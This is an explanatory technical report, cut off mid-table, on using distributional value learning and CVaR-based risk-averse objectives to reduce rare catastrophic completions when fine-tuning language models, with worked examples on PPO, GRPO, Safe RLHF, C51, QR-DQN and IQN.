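# Distributional value learning and risk-averse objectives for reducing rare catastrophic outputs in language-model fine-tuning

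## Language-model fine-tuning and the problem of rare catastrophic completions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It learns to do this by predicting an enormous amount of existing text, and a model with only that training will continue a hateful paragraph as readily as a helpful one. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further towards the behaviour they want. The last stage of fine-tuning commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes completions (full responses to prompts), a scoring procedure gives each completion a number, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

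The standard form of this procedure maximises the average score. A model with an excellent average can still, once in many thousands of answers, produce a catastrophic completion, meaning a text far more harmful than an ordinary bad answer, such as one that encourages a user who is considering suicide to go through with it. Two older ideas from reinforcement learning are relevant to this problem. Distributional value learning predicts the probability distribution of the scores that might follow from a given point, whereas standard methods predict only the average. Risk-averse objectives replace the average with a quantity that gives bad outcomes more weight. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

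### Writing text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for text. The first state is the prompt, and each later state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which is appended to the text to form the new state. The process stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The finished completion then receives a single number R as its reward, and every earlier step receives zero. The model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

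The return is the total reward from a given point to the end. Many reinforcement-learning problems discount later rewards, but Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, note that work on language models often omits discounting because there are no intermediate rewards to weigh against the final one. Without discounting, the return from any prefix is the final reward, R. Language models also differ from, say, a robot that may slip when it decides to step forward, because the token a model chooses is always the one appended. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling.

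For mathematics problems a program can often check the answer and supply R. For open conversation developers usually train a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement. People compare two completions of the same prompt, and the scorer's parameters are fitted so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ equals $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Since the scorer has seen only certain kinds of text, its numbers deserve less trust elsewhere, and a policy that chases them without limit can drift into odd text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

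$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a completion, π the policy, and β the weight of the penalty. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over completions sampled from the policy. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and many implementations subtract each term from the reward at that token's step. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy to completions that the reward model scores accurately and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

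### PPO, GRPO and the optimum of the penalised objective

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older of the two main training algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains two networks, the policy (the actor) and a critic that predicts the return from a partial completion. The current policy writes a batch of completions, and for each token the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO removes any gain from pushing the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. The critic is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns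 to predict the mean return as a single number and discards any other information in the training data about the spread of returns.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, gives two reasons: the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last. GRPO instead samples a group of completions for the same prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run), scores them, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that completion. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss. When all completions in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no gradient apart from the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025)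 points out.

Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how severe a catastrophe is. Suppose that 63 completions in a group of 64 earn a reward of 1 and the last earns −100. The last completion's advantage is about −7.9. If it had earned −10,000, its advantage would still be about −7.9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the outlier's distance from the other rewards. In this simple case, the update reflects that one completion was much worse than the others, but not how much worse. GRPO therefore follows the average reward only after rescaling it for each prompt.

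The penalised objective itself has an exact solution. For each prompt,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^{*}$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by exp(R/β) and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. In terms of $\pi^{*}$, the objective for a single prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^{*}$ is the unique maximizer.

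This solution complicates the usual objection to average-reward objectives. Compare a completion that scores −100 with one that scores 1. At the optimum, the odds of the bad one against the good one are the reference model's odds times $e^{-101/\beta}$. With a heavy penalty of β = 10, that factor is about 0.00004, and with the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, it is effectively zero. An average-reward objective, solved exactly and with accurate scores, would therefore nearly eliminate catastrophic completions, though their probability would never reach zero. The reduction is much smaller if the reward model scores the catastrophe at −2. With β = 1, the factor is then $e^{-3}$, and a one-in-a-thousand failure becomes roughly a one-in-20,000 failure. Real training also stops well short of the exact solution. It uses a finite number of samples and adjusts one network that serves all prompts, so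 a change that removes harmful completions for some prompts may reduce quality for others.

### Why an average hides a tail

That last difficulty makes the choice between imperfect policies matter. Take two that training might reach. Policy A earns 1 with probability 0.999 and −100 with probability 0.001. Policy B, a more guarded assistant, always earns 0.8. The average for A is

$$0.999\times 1+0.001\times(-100)=0.899,$$

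so an objective that counts only the average, which the literature calls risk-neutral, ranks A above B. The catastrophe has taken a tenth of a point off A's score. A policy that never did anything terrible and was a little dull would look the same from its average.

Changing the disaster's score from −100 to −200 would lower A's average to 0.799, and B would win. Anyone who could assign a trustworthy score to every harm would have little need for a risk measure. But comparisons between pairs of completions are poor evidence for such scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 10 already implies that people prefer the better completion 99.995% of the time, and a gap of 100 implies practically the same, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from human choices.

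Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with completions of at most two tokens, short enough that they could compute exactly the total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler critic-free method cut this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad completion only when the model samples it, which happens less often as the model improves. Their own method, which searches for low-reward completions, reached a much lower probability, while average reward was almost identical across the methods. Swear words in two-token completions are far from a catastrophe in deployment, but the experiment shows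 that policies with nearly the same average reward can have very different tails.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two quantities from finance describe the tail directly. Fix a risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that matter, so that a smaller α means more risk aversion. Value at risk is the threshold b that marks off this fraction:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=b=\inf\{r:\ P(R\le r)\ge\alpha\}.$$

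It is the score at the edge of the tail, and it carries no information about how bad things get beyond the edge. CVaR averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du.$$

Many papers, Chaudhary and colleagues among them, write CVaR more simply as the average of R given that R ≤ b. For a smooth distribution the two formulas agree. They part when single values carry sizeable probability, a problem that Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, examined for financial losses; expected shortfall is another name for the same idea. Policy A shows how large the gap can be. At α = 0.01 the threshold b is 1, because outcomes below 1 make up only a tenth of one per cent. Every outcome of A satisfies R ≤ 1, so the simple formula returns the plain mean, 0.899, and the catastrophe disappears from view again. The integral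 takes exactly the worst 1% of probability, which consists of 0.001 at −100 and 0.009 at 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}(A)=\frac{0.001\times(-100)+0.009\times 1}{0.01}=-9.1.$$

B always earns 0.8, so its CVaR is 0.8 at every level, and the ranking reverses. Finance papers usually define CVaR on the upper tail of losses, so their 99% level often corresponds to α = 0.01 here.

| Risk level α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
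|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain average) | 1 | 0.899 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −9.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | −100 | −100 | 0.8 |

Value at risk ranks A above B until α falls to the probability of the failure, at which point A's value at risk drops abruptly by 101 points. CVaR changes gradually as α falls, and it ranks B above A for every α below about one half.

The right α depends on how rare the failure is, and even very rare failures matter at deployment scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each of them sent one query a week, a failure with probability one in a million would occur about 1,200 times a week, and Policy A's one-in-a-thousand failure would occur 1.2 million times. If A's failure probability were instead one in a million, with its rewards unchanged, its CVaR at α = 0.01 would be 0.99, above B's 0.8, because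 the worst 1% of completions would consist almost entirely of good ones. For failures this rare, CVaR at a risk level of 1% or 5% behaves almost like the average, and it would rank B above A only at α below about 0.0005.

### Constraining the average harm

A more familiar remedy still optimizes an average but scores harm separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark each completion as harmful or harmless, which push the cost of harmful completions above zero and that of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues start by requiring that the cost be at most zero for every completion the policy can write. They find this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead, $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$, where C is the cost of a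 completion and d is an adjustable margin. Training alternates between improving the policy on R − λC, where R is the reward, and updating the multiplier λ, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

At any given moment, therefore, the policy is still maximising the average of R − λC, in which the negative costs of harmless completions offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, one at cost −10 and the other at cost 5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though one answer is harmful. Similarly, 999 completions at cost −1 and one catastrophic completion at cost 900 still average below zero, at −0.099. Raising the margin d lowers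 the permitted average, but a policy can meet the stricter limit by further reducing the cost scores of answers that are already harmless.

Peng and colleagues also tested this effect, starting from a model whose average cost already met the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. When they replaced C with max(C, 0), so that a harmless answer earns no credit, the number of unsafe answers fell. Because unsafe answers were so frequent in this model, the result is evidence about common harms rather than rare ones. Clipping the cost at zero stops harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, but for any fixed λ a rare harm still enters the objective as its probability times its size, as policy A's disaster did.

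Safe RLHF can still reduce everyday harm. Dai and colleagues report that, over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, human judges found the model both more helpful and less harmful. The average-cost constraint remains a standard point of comparison, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it in the same form. One reason Chaudhary and colleagues give for optimising CVaR instead is that the average-cost constraint lets good completions offset bad ones.

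### What a method estimates and what it prefers

Distributional value learning and CVaR often appear together, but they are separate techniques. Distributional learning changes what the system estimates, whereas the policy it selects depends on the objective, which can be a risk-averse one such as CVaR.

Policies A and B illustrate the separation. Before the first token, an ordinary critic trained on A's completions predicts a return of 0.899. A distributional critic predicts −100 with probability 0.001 and 1 with probability 0.999. It can learn this through distributional Bellman updates, which build the return distribution at one state from the distributions at the states that can follow it. If the training algorithm then uses the mean of that distribution to compute advantages, as a risk-neutral method does, the value is again 0.899 and A still scores higher than B. Training discourages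 the catastrophe no more than before, even though the critic predicts it correctly. Any reduction in catastrophic completions would have to be indirect, for instance if the distributional critic estimated the mean more accurately.

CVaR can be optimised without a distributional critic. The basic gradient estimate that Chaudhary and colleagues describe takes a batch of completions, finds the empirical threshold below which the worst fraction α lies, and computes the update from those completions alone. It requires no prediction of the return distribution at any prefix, but it discards most of the batch. With α = 0.01, a batch of 1,000 completions leaves ten to learn from. A distributional critic could in principle make better use of the data by supplying tail information at every token, although CVaR is awkward to optimise step by step because the tail of the final return is not a simple average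 of the tails at later states.

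## Distributional Bellman updates and what they optimise

The return from any state is the next reward plus the return from the state that follows. Standard value learning uses this fact to train a critic before an episode is over. Write Q(s,a) for the average return after action a in state s, and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The Bellman equation for averages is

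$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big],$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Distributional learning keeps this recursion and drops the expectation. Let Z(s,a) be the random return itself, so that Q(s,a) is its mean. Then

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r+\gamma\,Z(s',a').$$

The D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, although they need not be the same number in any one run. The randomness on the right-hand side comes from the reward, the next state and action, and everything that happens afterwards. The equation dates back to the 1970s and 1980s, and Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) built a widely copied algorithm on it in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. They stress that Z describes chance in the task and in the policy. It does not measure uncertainty about the critic, so a badly trained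 critic can predict a narrow distribution that is wrong.

### One update by hand

Suppose an action pays a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. With probability 0.9 it leads to a safe state, where the return is always 10. With probability 0.1 it leads to a risky state, where the return is 0 or −20 with equal chance. The distributional Bellman update first mixes the two next-state distributions, which gives 10 with probability 0.9, and 0 and −20 with probability 0.05 each. It then multiplies every outcome by 0.9 and adds the reward:

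| Return at the next state | Times 0.9, plus 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −20 | −17 | 0.05 |

The mean of the new distribution is 8.2. An ordinary critic computes the same mean from the two next-state means, 10 and −10, since 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 8.2. It stores only this mean, which never occurs as an actual return. The distributional critic also stores the one-in-twenty chance of a return of −17.

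### When repeated updates converge

For a fixed policy, repeating this update from any starting guess leads to the true return distribution. The proof needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are, and Bellemare and colleagues use the Wasserstein metric:

$$W_p(U,V)=\Big(\int_0^1\big|F_U^{-1}(\tau)-F_V^{-1}(\tau)\big|^p\,d\tau\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile at level τ, also called the value at risk. With p = 1 the metric is the average gap between matching quantiles, and with p = ∞ it is the largest gap. Bellemare and colleagues take the largest distance over all states and actions and prove that each update multiplies this distance by at most γ, so the update is a contraction.

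This follows from the steps of the worked example. Mixing next-state distributions cannot move two estimates further apart than they were at the next state where they differed most. Multiplying by γ shrinks every gap by that factor, and adding the same reward to both estimates leaves the gaps unchanged. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates leave about half a per cent of the initial error. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary critics, which estimate only means, converge at the same rate.

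Whether the update is a contraction depends on the metric, and it is not one in total variation or KL divergence. For example, if one critic predicts a return of exactly 0 and another predicts exactly 1, discounting by 0.9 changes the predictions to 0 and 0.9. They are closer but still do not overlap, so total variation distance, which compares only the probabilities of events, stays at its maximum.

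Convergence is weaker in control, where the policy changes as the critic learns. The usual update backs up the distribution of the next-state action with the highest mean. The means still converge exponentially fast to their optimal values, but the distributions need not converge. Bellemare and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. The first leads to the second, where a safe action returns 0 and a gamble returns 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal chance. If ε = 0.01, the gamble has a mean of 0.01 and is optimal. But if the critic underestimates both of the gamble's outcomes by 0.02, their estimated mean is −0.01, so the update uses the safe action and assigns the first state a certain return of 0. Without discounting, the correct return there is 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance, so a Wasserstein error of 0.02 has grown to 1, although the mean is off by only 0.01.

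When ε = 0, the two actions tie, and a tie-breaking rule that depends on the current estimate can make the distribution alternate forever. A consistent ordering of the optimal policies restores a unique fixed point, but doesn't guarantee that the updates reach it. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour arises in practice.

### Fixed bins: C51

No program can store an arbitrary distribution, so a practical algorithm needs a simplified format. C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced, uses 51 fixed returns, or bins, and learns the probability of each. It modifies DQN (deep Q-network), which reads the screen of an Atari game and predicts the mean return of every available action. For each action, C51 predicts probabilities for the returns −10, −9.6 and so on up to 10. One training step runs as follows:

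1. Take a recorded transition, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.
2. Compute the mean of the predicted distribution for each action in s′, and select the action a\* with the highest mean.
3. Move each bin value z to r + γz, and cut the result off at −10 or 10 if it falls outside that range.
4. Split the probability of each moved value between the two nearest bins, with the larger share going to the nearer one. A value of 1.1, for example, gives a quarter of its probability to 0.8 and three quarters to 1.2, which keeps the mean at 1.1.
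5. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss $-\sum_i m_i\log p_i(s,a)$, where $m_i$ is the target probability of bin i from step 4 and $p_i$ is the network's prediction.

The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance, but that distance is hard to use as a training loss because a learner has only sampled transitions. The prediction that minimises the average Wasserstein distance to samples generally differs from the one that minimises the distance to the true distribution. Training with cross-entropy avoids this problem, but the convergence proof then does not fully cover the algorithm.

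The fixed range can make C51 understate catastrophic losses. In the earlier example, C51 with its Atari settings would record policy A's one-in-a-thousand return of −100 as −10, and put A's mean at 0.989 instead of 0.899. Extending the range down to −100 would fix this, but the 51 bins would then be 2.2 apart. A's usual reward of 1 and policy B's constant 0.8 would fall between the same two bins, and would differ only by a small shift in probability from one bin to the other.

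### Quantiles: QR-DQN and IQN

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, which reverses the format by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. For each action, it predicts N numbers $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, each with probability 1/N. Each $\theta_i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau_i=(2i-1)/(2N)$, the midpoint of its slice of probability. This choice of levels minimises the 1-Wasserstein distance to the target. The method needs no preset range of returns because the numbers can take any value.

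To learn a quantile from samples, QR-DQN uses the quantile regression loss

$$\rho_\tau(u)=u\,\big(\tau-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big),\qquad u=\text{target}-\theta.$$

A target above the estimate pulls the estimate up with strength τ, and a target below pulls it down with strength 1 − τ. The pulls balance when a fraction τ of the targets lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the quantile. At τ = 0.05, a target below the estimate pulls 19 times as hard as one above it. For one transition, the full loss compares every predicted quantile with every quantile of the target:

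$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\rho_{\tau_i}\big(r+\gamma\,\theta_j(s',a^*)-\theta_i(s,a)\big).$$

As in C51, a\* is the action with the highest mean. The best-scoring version of QR-DQN also smooths the sharp corner of the loss at zero (the Huber variant), so the minimum of the loss is no longer exactly the quantile.

For a fixed policy, Dabney and colleagues proved that the exact Bellman update followed by this quantile approximation is still a contraction in W∞, the largest gap between matching quantiles. This result does not carry over directly to the Wasserstein distances W_p with finite p. Learning from samples is harder to analyse because the updates do not approximate a contraction and may have several fixed points. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) nevertheless proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the basic sampled algorithm converges.

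The number of quantiles limits which failures the critic can represent. QR-DQN used N = 200 on Atari, so its lowest quantile was at level 0.0025. Policy A fails with probability 0.001, so its quantiles at level 0.0025 and above are all 1. A perfectly trained critic with 200 quantiles would therefore represent A as a policy that always earns 1. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest is −100 and the other 999 are 1, so the critic represents both the tail and the mean of 0.899 exactly.

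*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed grid with an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. Each training step draws random levels for the prediction and for the target, and applies the same pairwise loss. To choose an action, the standard version averages the predicted quantiles at 32 random levels. IQN's accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training, but still only one draw in a thousand gives a level below 0.001, where A's failure lies.

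### The Atari results

These algorithms became known for their scores on 57 Atari games. Researchers usually express each score as a percentage of a human player's and report the mean or median over games.

| Algorithm | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% |

The figures are each algorithm's best scores during training, and they come from different numbers of training runs. The IQN paper reports a lower mean (864%) and median (193%) for QR-DQN, averaged over three runs. A single game can also change the mean substantially. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% because evaluation episodes in Atlantis had run past the standard 30 minutes. The correction did not change the median. Despite these caveats, the improvement over DQN was large for its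 time.

### The highest mean still wins

All the scores in the table come from agents that chose actions by mean return. Such an agent would pick policy A over policy B, however accurately it had learned A's tail. The stored distribution also allows other rules, such as ranking actions by CVaR, but a developer has to replace the selection rule to use them.

Agents of this kind can look cautious when caution also raises the average return. Bellemare and colleagues show C51's predictions at a moment in *Space Invaders* when three of the actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The predicted distributions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of 0. This lowers their means below those of the safe actions, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest mean avoids them.

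### When distributional and ordinary learning coincide

Learning the full return distribution does not obviously help an agent that uses only its mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ordinary and a distributional learner that start with the same means and receive the same sequence of experience. In many settings, their means stay identical at every step. This is because the mean of r + γZ(s′,a′) is r + γQ(s′,a′), the ordinary target, and C51 preserves means when it splits probability between neighbouring bins. Two learners with the same means choose the same actions, so in these settings the distributional one cannot have less noisy estimates of the mean or a better policy.

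Lyle and colleagues prove this for critics that store a separate entry for each state-action pair, provided any fixed bins cover all attainable returns. With evenly spaced bins, it also holds for some gradient-based updates and for critics that are linear in their features, as long as the update adjusts cumulative probabilities (the chance of a return at or below each bin). It can fail when the update adjusts each bin's probability separately, or when the critic is a non-linear function such as a neural network.

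Lyle and colleagues' experiments broadly fit the theory. In a 12-by-12 grid world, the cumulative version performed identically to ordinary Q-learning given the same random seed. On two simple control tasks with linear critics, the ordinary learner did better than the distributional ones, whose performance also dropped more when there were few features. When a two-layer neural network replaced the fixed features, C51 generally learned faster than DQN, though both reached the same final score. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax that C51 uses to turn its outputs into probabilities.

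The equivalence results do not cover quantile methods, which can change the mean even without a neural network. For example, 200 exact quantiles give Policy A a mean of 1. However, *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis by Rowland and others in which quantile learning adds some bias but reduces variance, and can estimate the mean more accurately than the ordinary method.

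Bellemare and colleagues suggest several other explanations for the gains with neural networks. Averaging over distributions may reduce the instability caused by a changing policy, cross-entropy may be an easy loss to optimise, and predicting many probabilities may teach the network more useful features than predicting one mean. Dabney and colleagues tested the last idea by training IQN with a single random quantile level per update, which should remove the benefit if it came from having many predictions in the loss. More levels sped up early learning considerably, but with one level IQN still reached about three times DQN's long-run score on six games. The test is not decisive, because the level changes between updates and the network still learns many predictions over time. Later theory points to lower-variance updates and to error bounds that tighten when returns vary little. In *Q♯*,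 Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this theory to support a language-model method that learns return distributions without Bellman updates.

These are all reasons why an agent might score better on average, but they give no reason to expect fewer catastrophes at a given average score.

### Why the extreme quantiles are the worst estimated

A developer who does want to act on the tail needs the lowest quantiles to be accurate, and these are usually the hardest to learn. The basic difficulty appears even without Bellman updates. Given n independent returns from a smooth distribution with density f, the variance of the estimated quantile at level τ is approximately

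$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2},$$

where $q_\tau$ is the true quantile. The numerator comes from chance variation in how many returns fall below $q_\tau$. Dividing by the squared density converts that error in probability into an error in return. Where outcomes are sparse, a small miscount moves the estimate a long way. For a normal distribution, the variance at the 1% level is about nine times that of the median, and at the 0.1% level it is about 56 times.

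Bellman updates add another source of error because their targets are estimates from later states. Cheng and colleagues derive the large-sample variance for this case, assuming a finite number of states, a fixed policy and n sampled transitions for every state and action. Their formula combines the sampling noise with a matrix describing how each quantile depends on the quantiles at the next states. It reduces to the expression above when γ = 0 and there is only one action. They also bound the largest error in any quantile by a term of order $\sqrt{N/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Under that bound, doubling the number of quantiles N requires about twice as much data to guarantee the same accuracy.

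Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that how the error grows with the number of quantiles, N, depends on the reward density near the ends of its range. If the density stays above some positive level throughout the range, the worst quantile's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of N. If the density falls to zero at the ends, the root-mean-square error over all quantiles still shrinks at this rate regardless of N, but the largest error may not. Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state example in which the variance of the lowest quantile grows almost in proportion to N along a sequence of ever finer grids. The average error can remain small despite this growth because each quantile has a weight of only 1/N in the average.

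A developer therefore faces a trade-off, because a critic with few quantiles cannot represent a rare failure like policy A's, and one with many may estimate the lowest quantiles badly. Risk measures make this worse, since at α = 0.01 a critic with 200 quantiles computes CVaR from only the lowest two. Both papers also assume that rewards have a continuous density with no gaps, which excludes a policy like A, whose returns are either 1 or −100. They do not cover neural networks or a policy that changes during training, so their rates are more useful for describing the difficulty than for estimating how much data a language model would need.

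Studies with neural networks report similar problems. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes unstable tail estimates to the scarcity of tail observations. It also notes that separately learned quantiles can cross, for example when the estimate for the 5% level is higher than the one for the 10% level. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later networks that keep the quantiles in order. This removes the inconsistency but adds no information about rare outcomes.

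Another approach uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that fits standard curves to values beyond a threshold. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) proposes it because quantile regression has high variance for rare, extreme returns. *EX-DRL* (2024) fits one such curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the low tail and draws extra samples from it to stabilise its estimates of the extreme quantiles. This can help when very bad outcomes are more severe versions of moderately bad ones, as with many financial losses. Policy A has no moderately bad returns to fit, so the data provide no basis for predicting a return of −100 until the learner has observed one.

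## CVaR as an objective for sequential decisions

Static CVaR is CVaR applied once to R, the total return of a whole run. Choosing the action with the highest CVaR of predicted return in each state can fail to maximise static CVaR, even if the critic predicts every tail perfectly, because the best action in a state may depend on outcomes that can no longer happen.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev form

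CVaR is awkward to optimise from its definition, because any change to the policy also moves the edge of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios with a method that finds the value at risk and optimises CVaR at the same time. For returns, where higher is better, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_b\Big\{\,b-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

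The notation $(x)_+$ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. So $(b-R)_+$ is the amount by which the return R falls short of the threshold b, and it is 0 when R is above b. The expression divides the average shortfall by α and subtracts the result from b.

Raising b by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and about δ·P(R<b)/α to the subtracted term. This increases the expression as long as P(R<b) is less than α, so the best b is the value at risk. Policy A from the earlier example, which earns 1 with probability 0.999 and −100 otherwise, illustrates this at α = 0.01. With b = 0 the expression is 0 − 100 × 0.001 × 100 = −10. With b = 1 it is 1 − 100 × 0.001 × 101 = −9.1, which is A's CVaR. With b = 2 every outcome is below b, and the expression drops to −108.1.

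For a fixed b, the policy enters this formula only through the average of $(b-R)_+$, and reinforcement learning has good tools for optimising averages. The developer chooses both the policy and b to maximise the expression, so they can be optimised in either order or together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second network that predicts b from the prompt and the risk level.

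### A preference that reverses

Suppose α = 0.5 and an agent flips a fair coin. Tails gives a reward of 100. On heads, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 10 or −4 with equal probability.

Before the coin flip, the worst half of outcomes is the heads branch. If the agent plans to bet, this half consists of 10 and −4 in equal parts, so the CVaR is 3. If it plans to take the sure option, the CVaR is 0, so the bet is better. Once the coin has landed on heads, however, the worst half of the bet is −4 alone, so the sure 0 is better. An agent that applies the same criterion again after the flip will therefore abandon its plan, a problem called time inconsistency.

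Now suppose that tails pays 0 instead of 100. Judged from the start, the worst half of outcomes under the bet then consists of the −4 and an equal share of zeros, so the bet's CVaR is −2. The sure option's CVaR is 0, which makes it the better action in the heads state, even though nothing about that state has changed. An ordinary Bellman equation needs a value for each action that depends only on the current state, and no such values can rank the two actions correctly in both versions of the game. Static CVaR therefore has no ordinary Bellman equation on the original states.

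The average never causes this problem, because the overall average is a weighted sum of the averages in the two branches. Raising the average after heads therefore also raises the overall average.

### Adding the remaining threshold to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, restore a Bellman equation by enlarging the state. "Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR, and they work with costs, so the signs here are reversed. Their method fixes b and looks for the policy with the smallest average shortfall. The agent keeps track of how much return it still needs to reach b. After a reward r, the remaining threshold becomes (b − r)/γ, or simply b − r without discounting. If W(s,b) is the smallest achievable average shortfall from state s with remaining threshold b, then

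$$W(s,b)=\min_a\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[W\Big(s',\frac{b-r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big],\qquad W(\text{end},b)=b_+.$$

This is an ordinary decision problem on pairs of state and threshold. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs no other information about its history. An outer search then finds the b that maximises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression.

In the coin game with tails paying 100, the heads branch has probability one half and 1/α is 2. For any b up to 100, the two factors cancel, and the expression is b minus the shortfall after heads:

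| Threshold b | Shortfall with the sure 0 | Average shortfall with the bet | Better choice | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | sure 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | sure 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | either | 0 |
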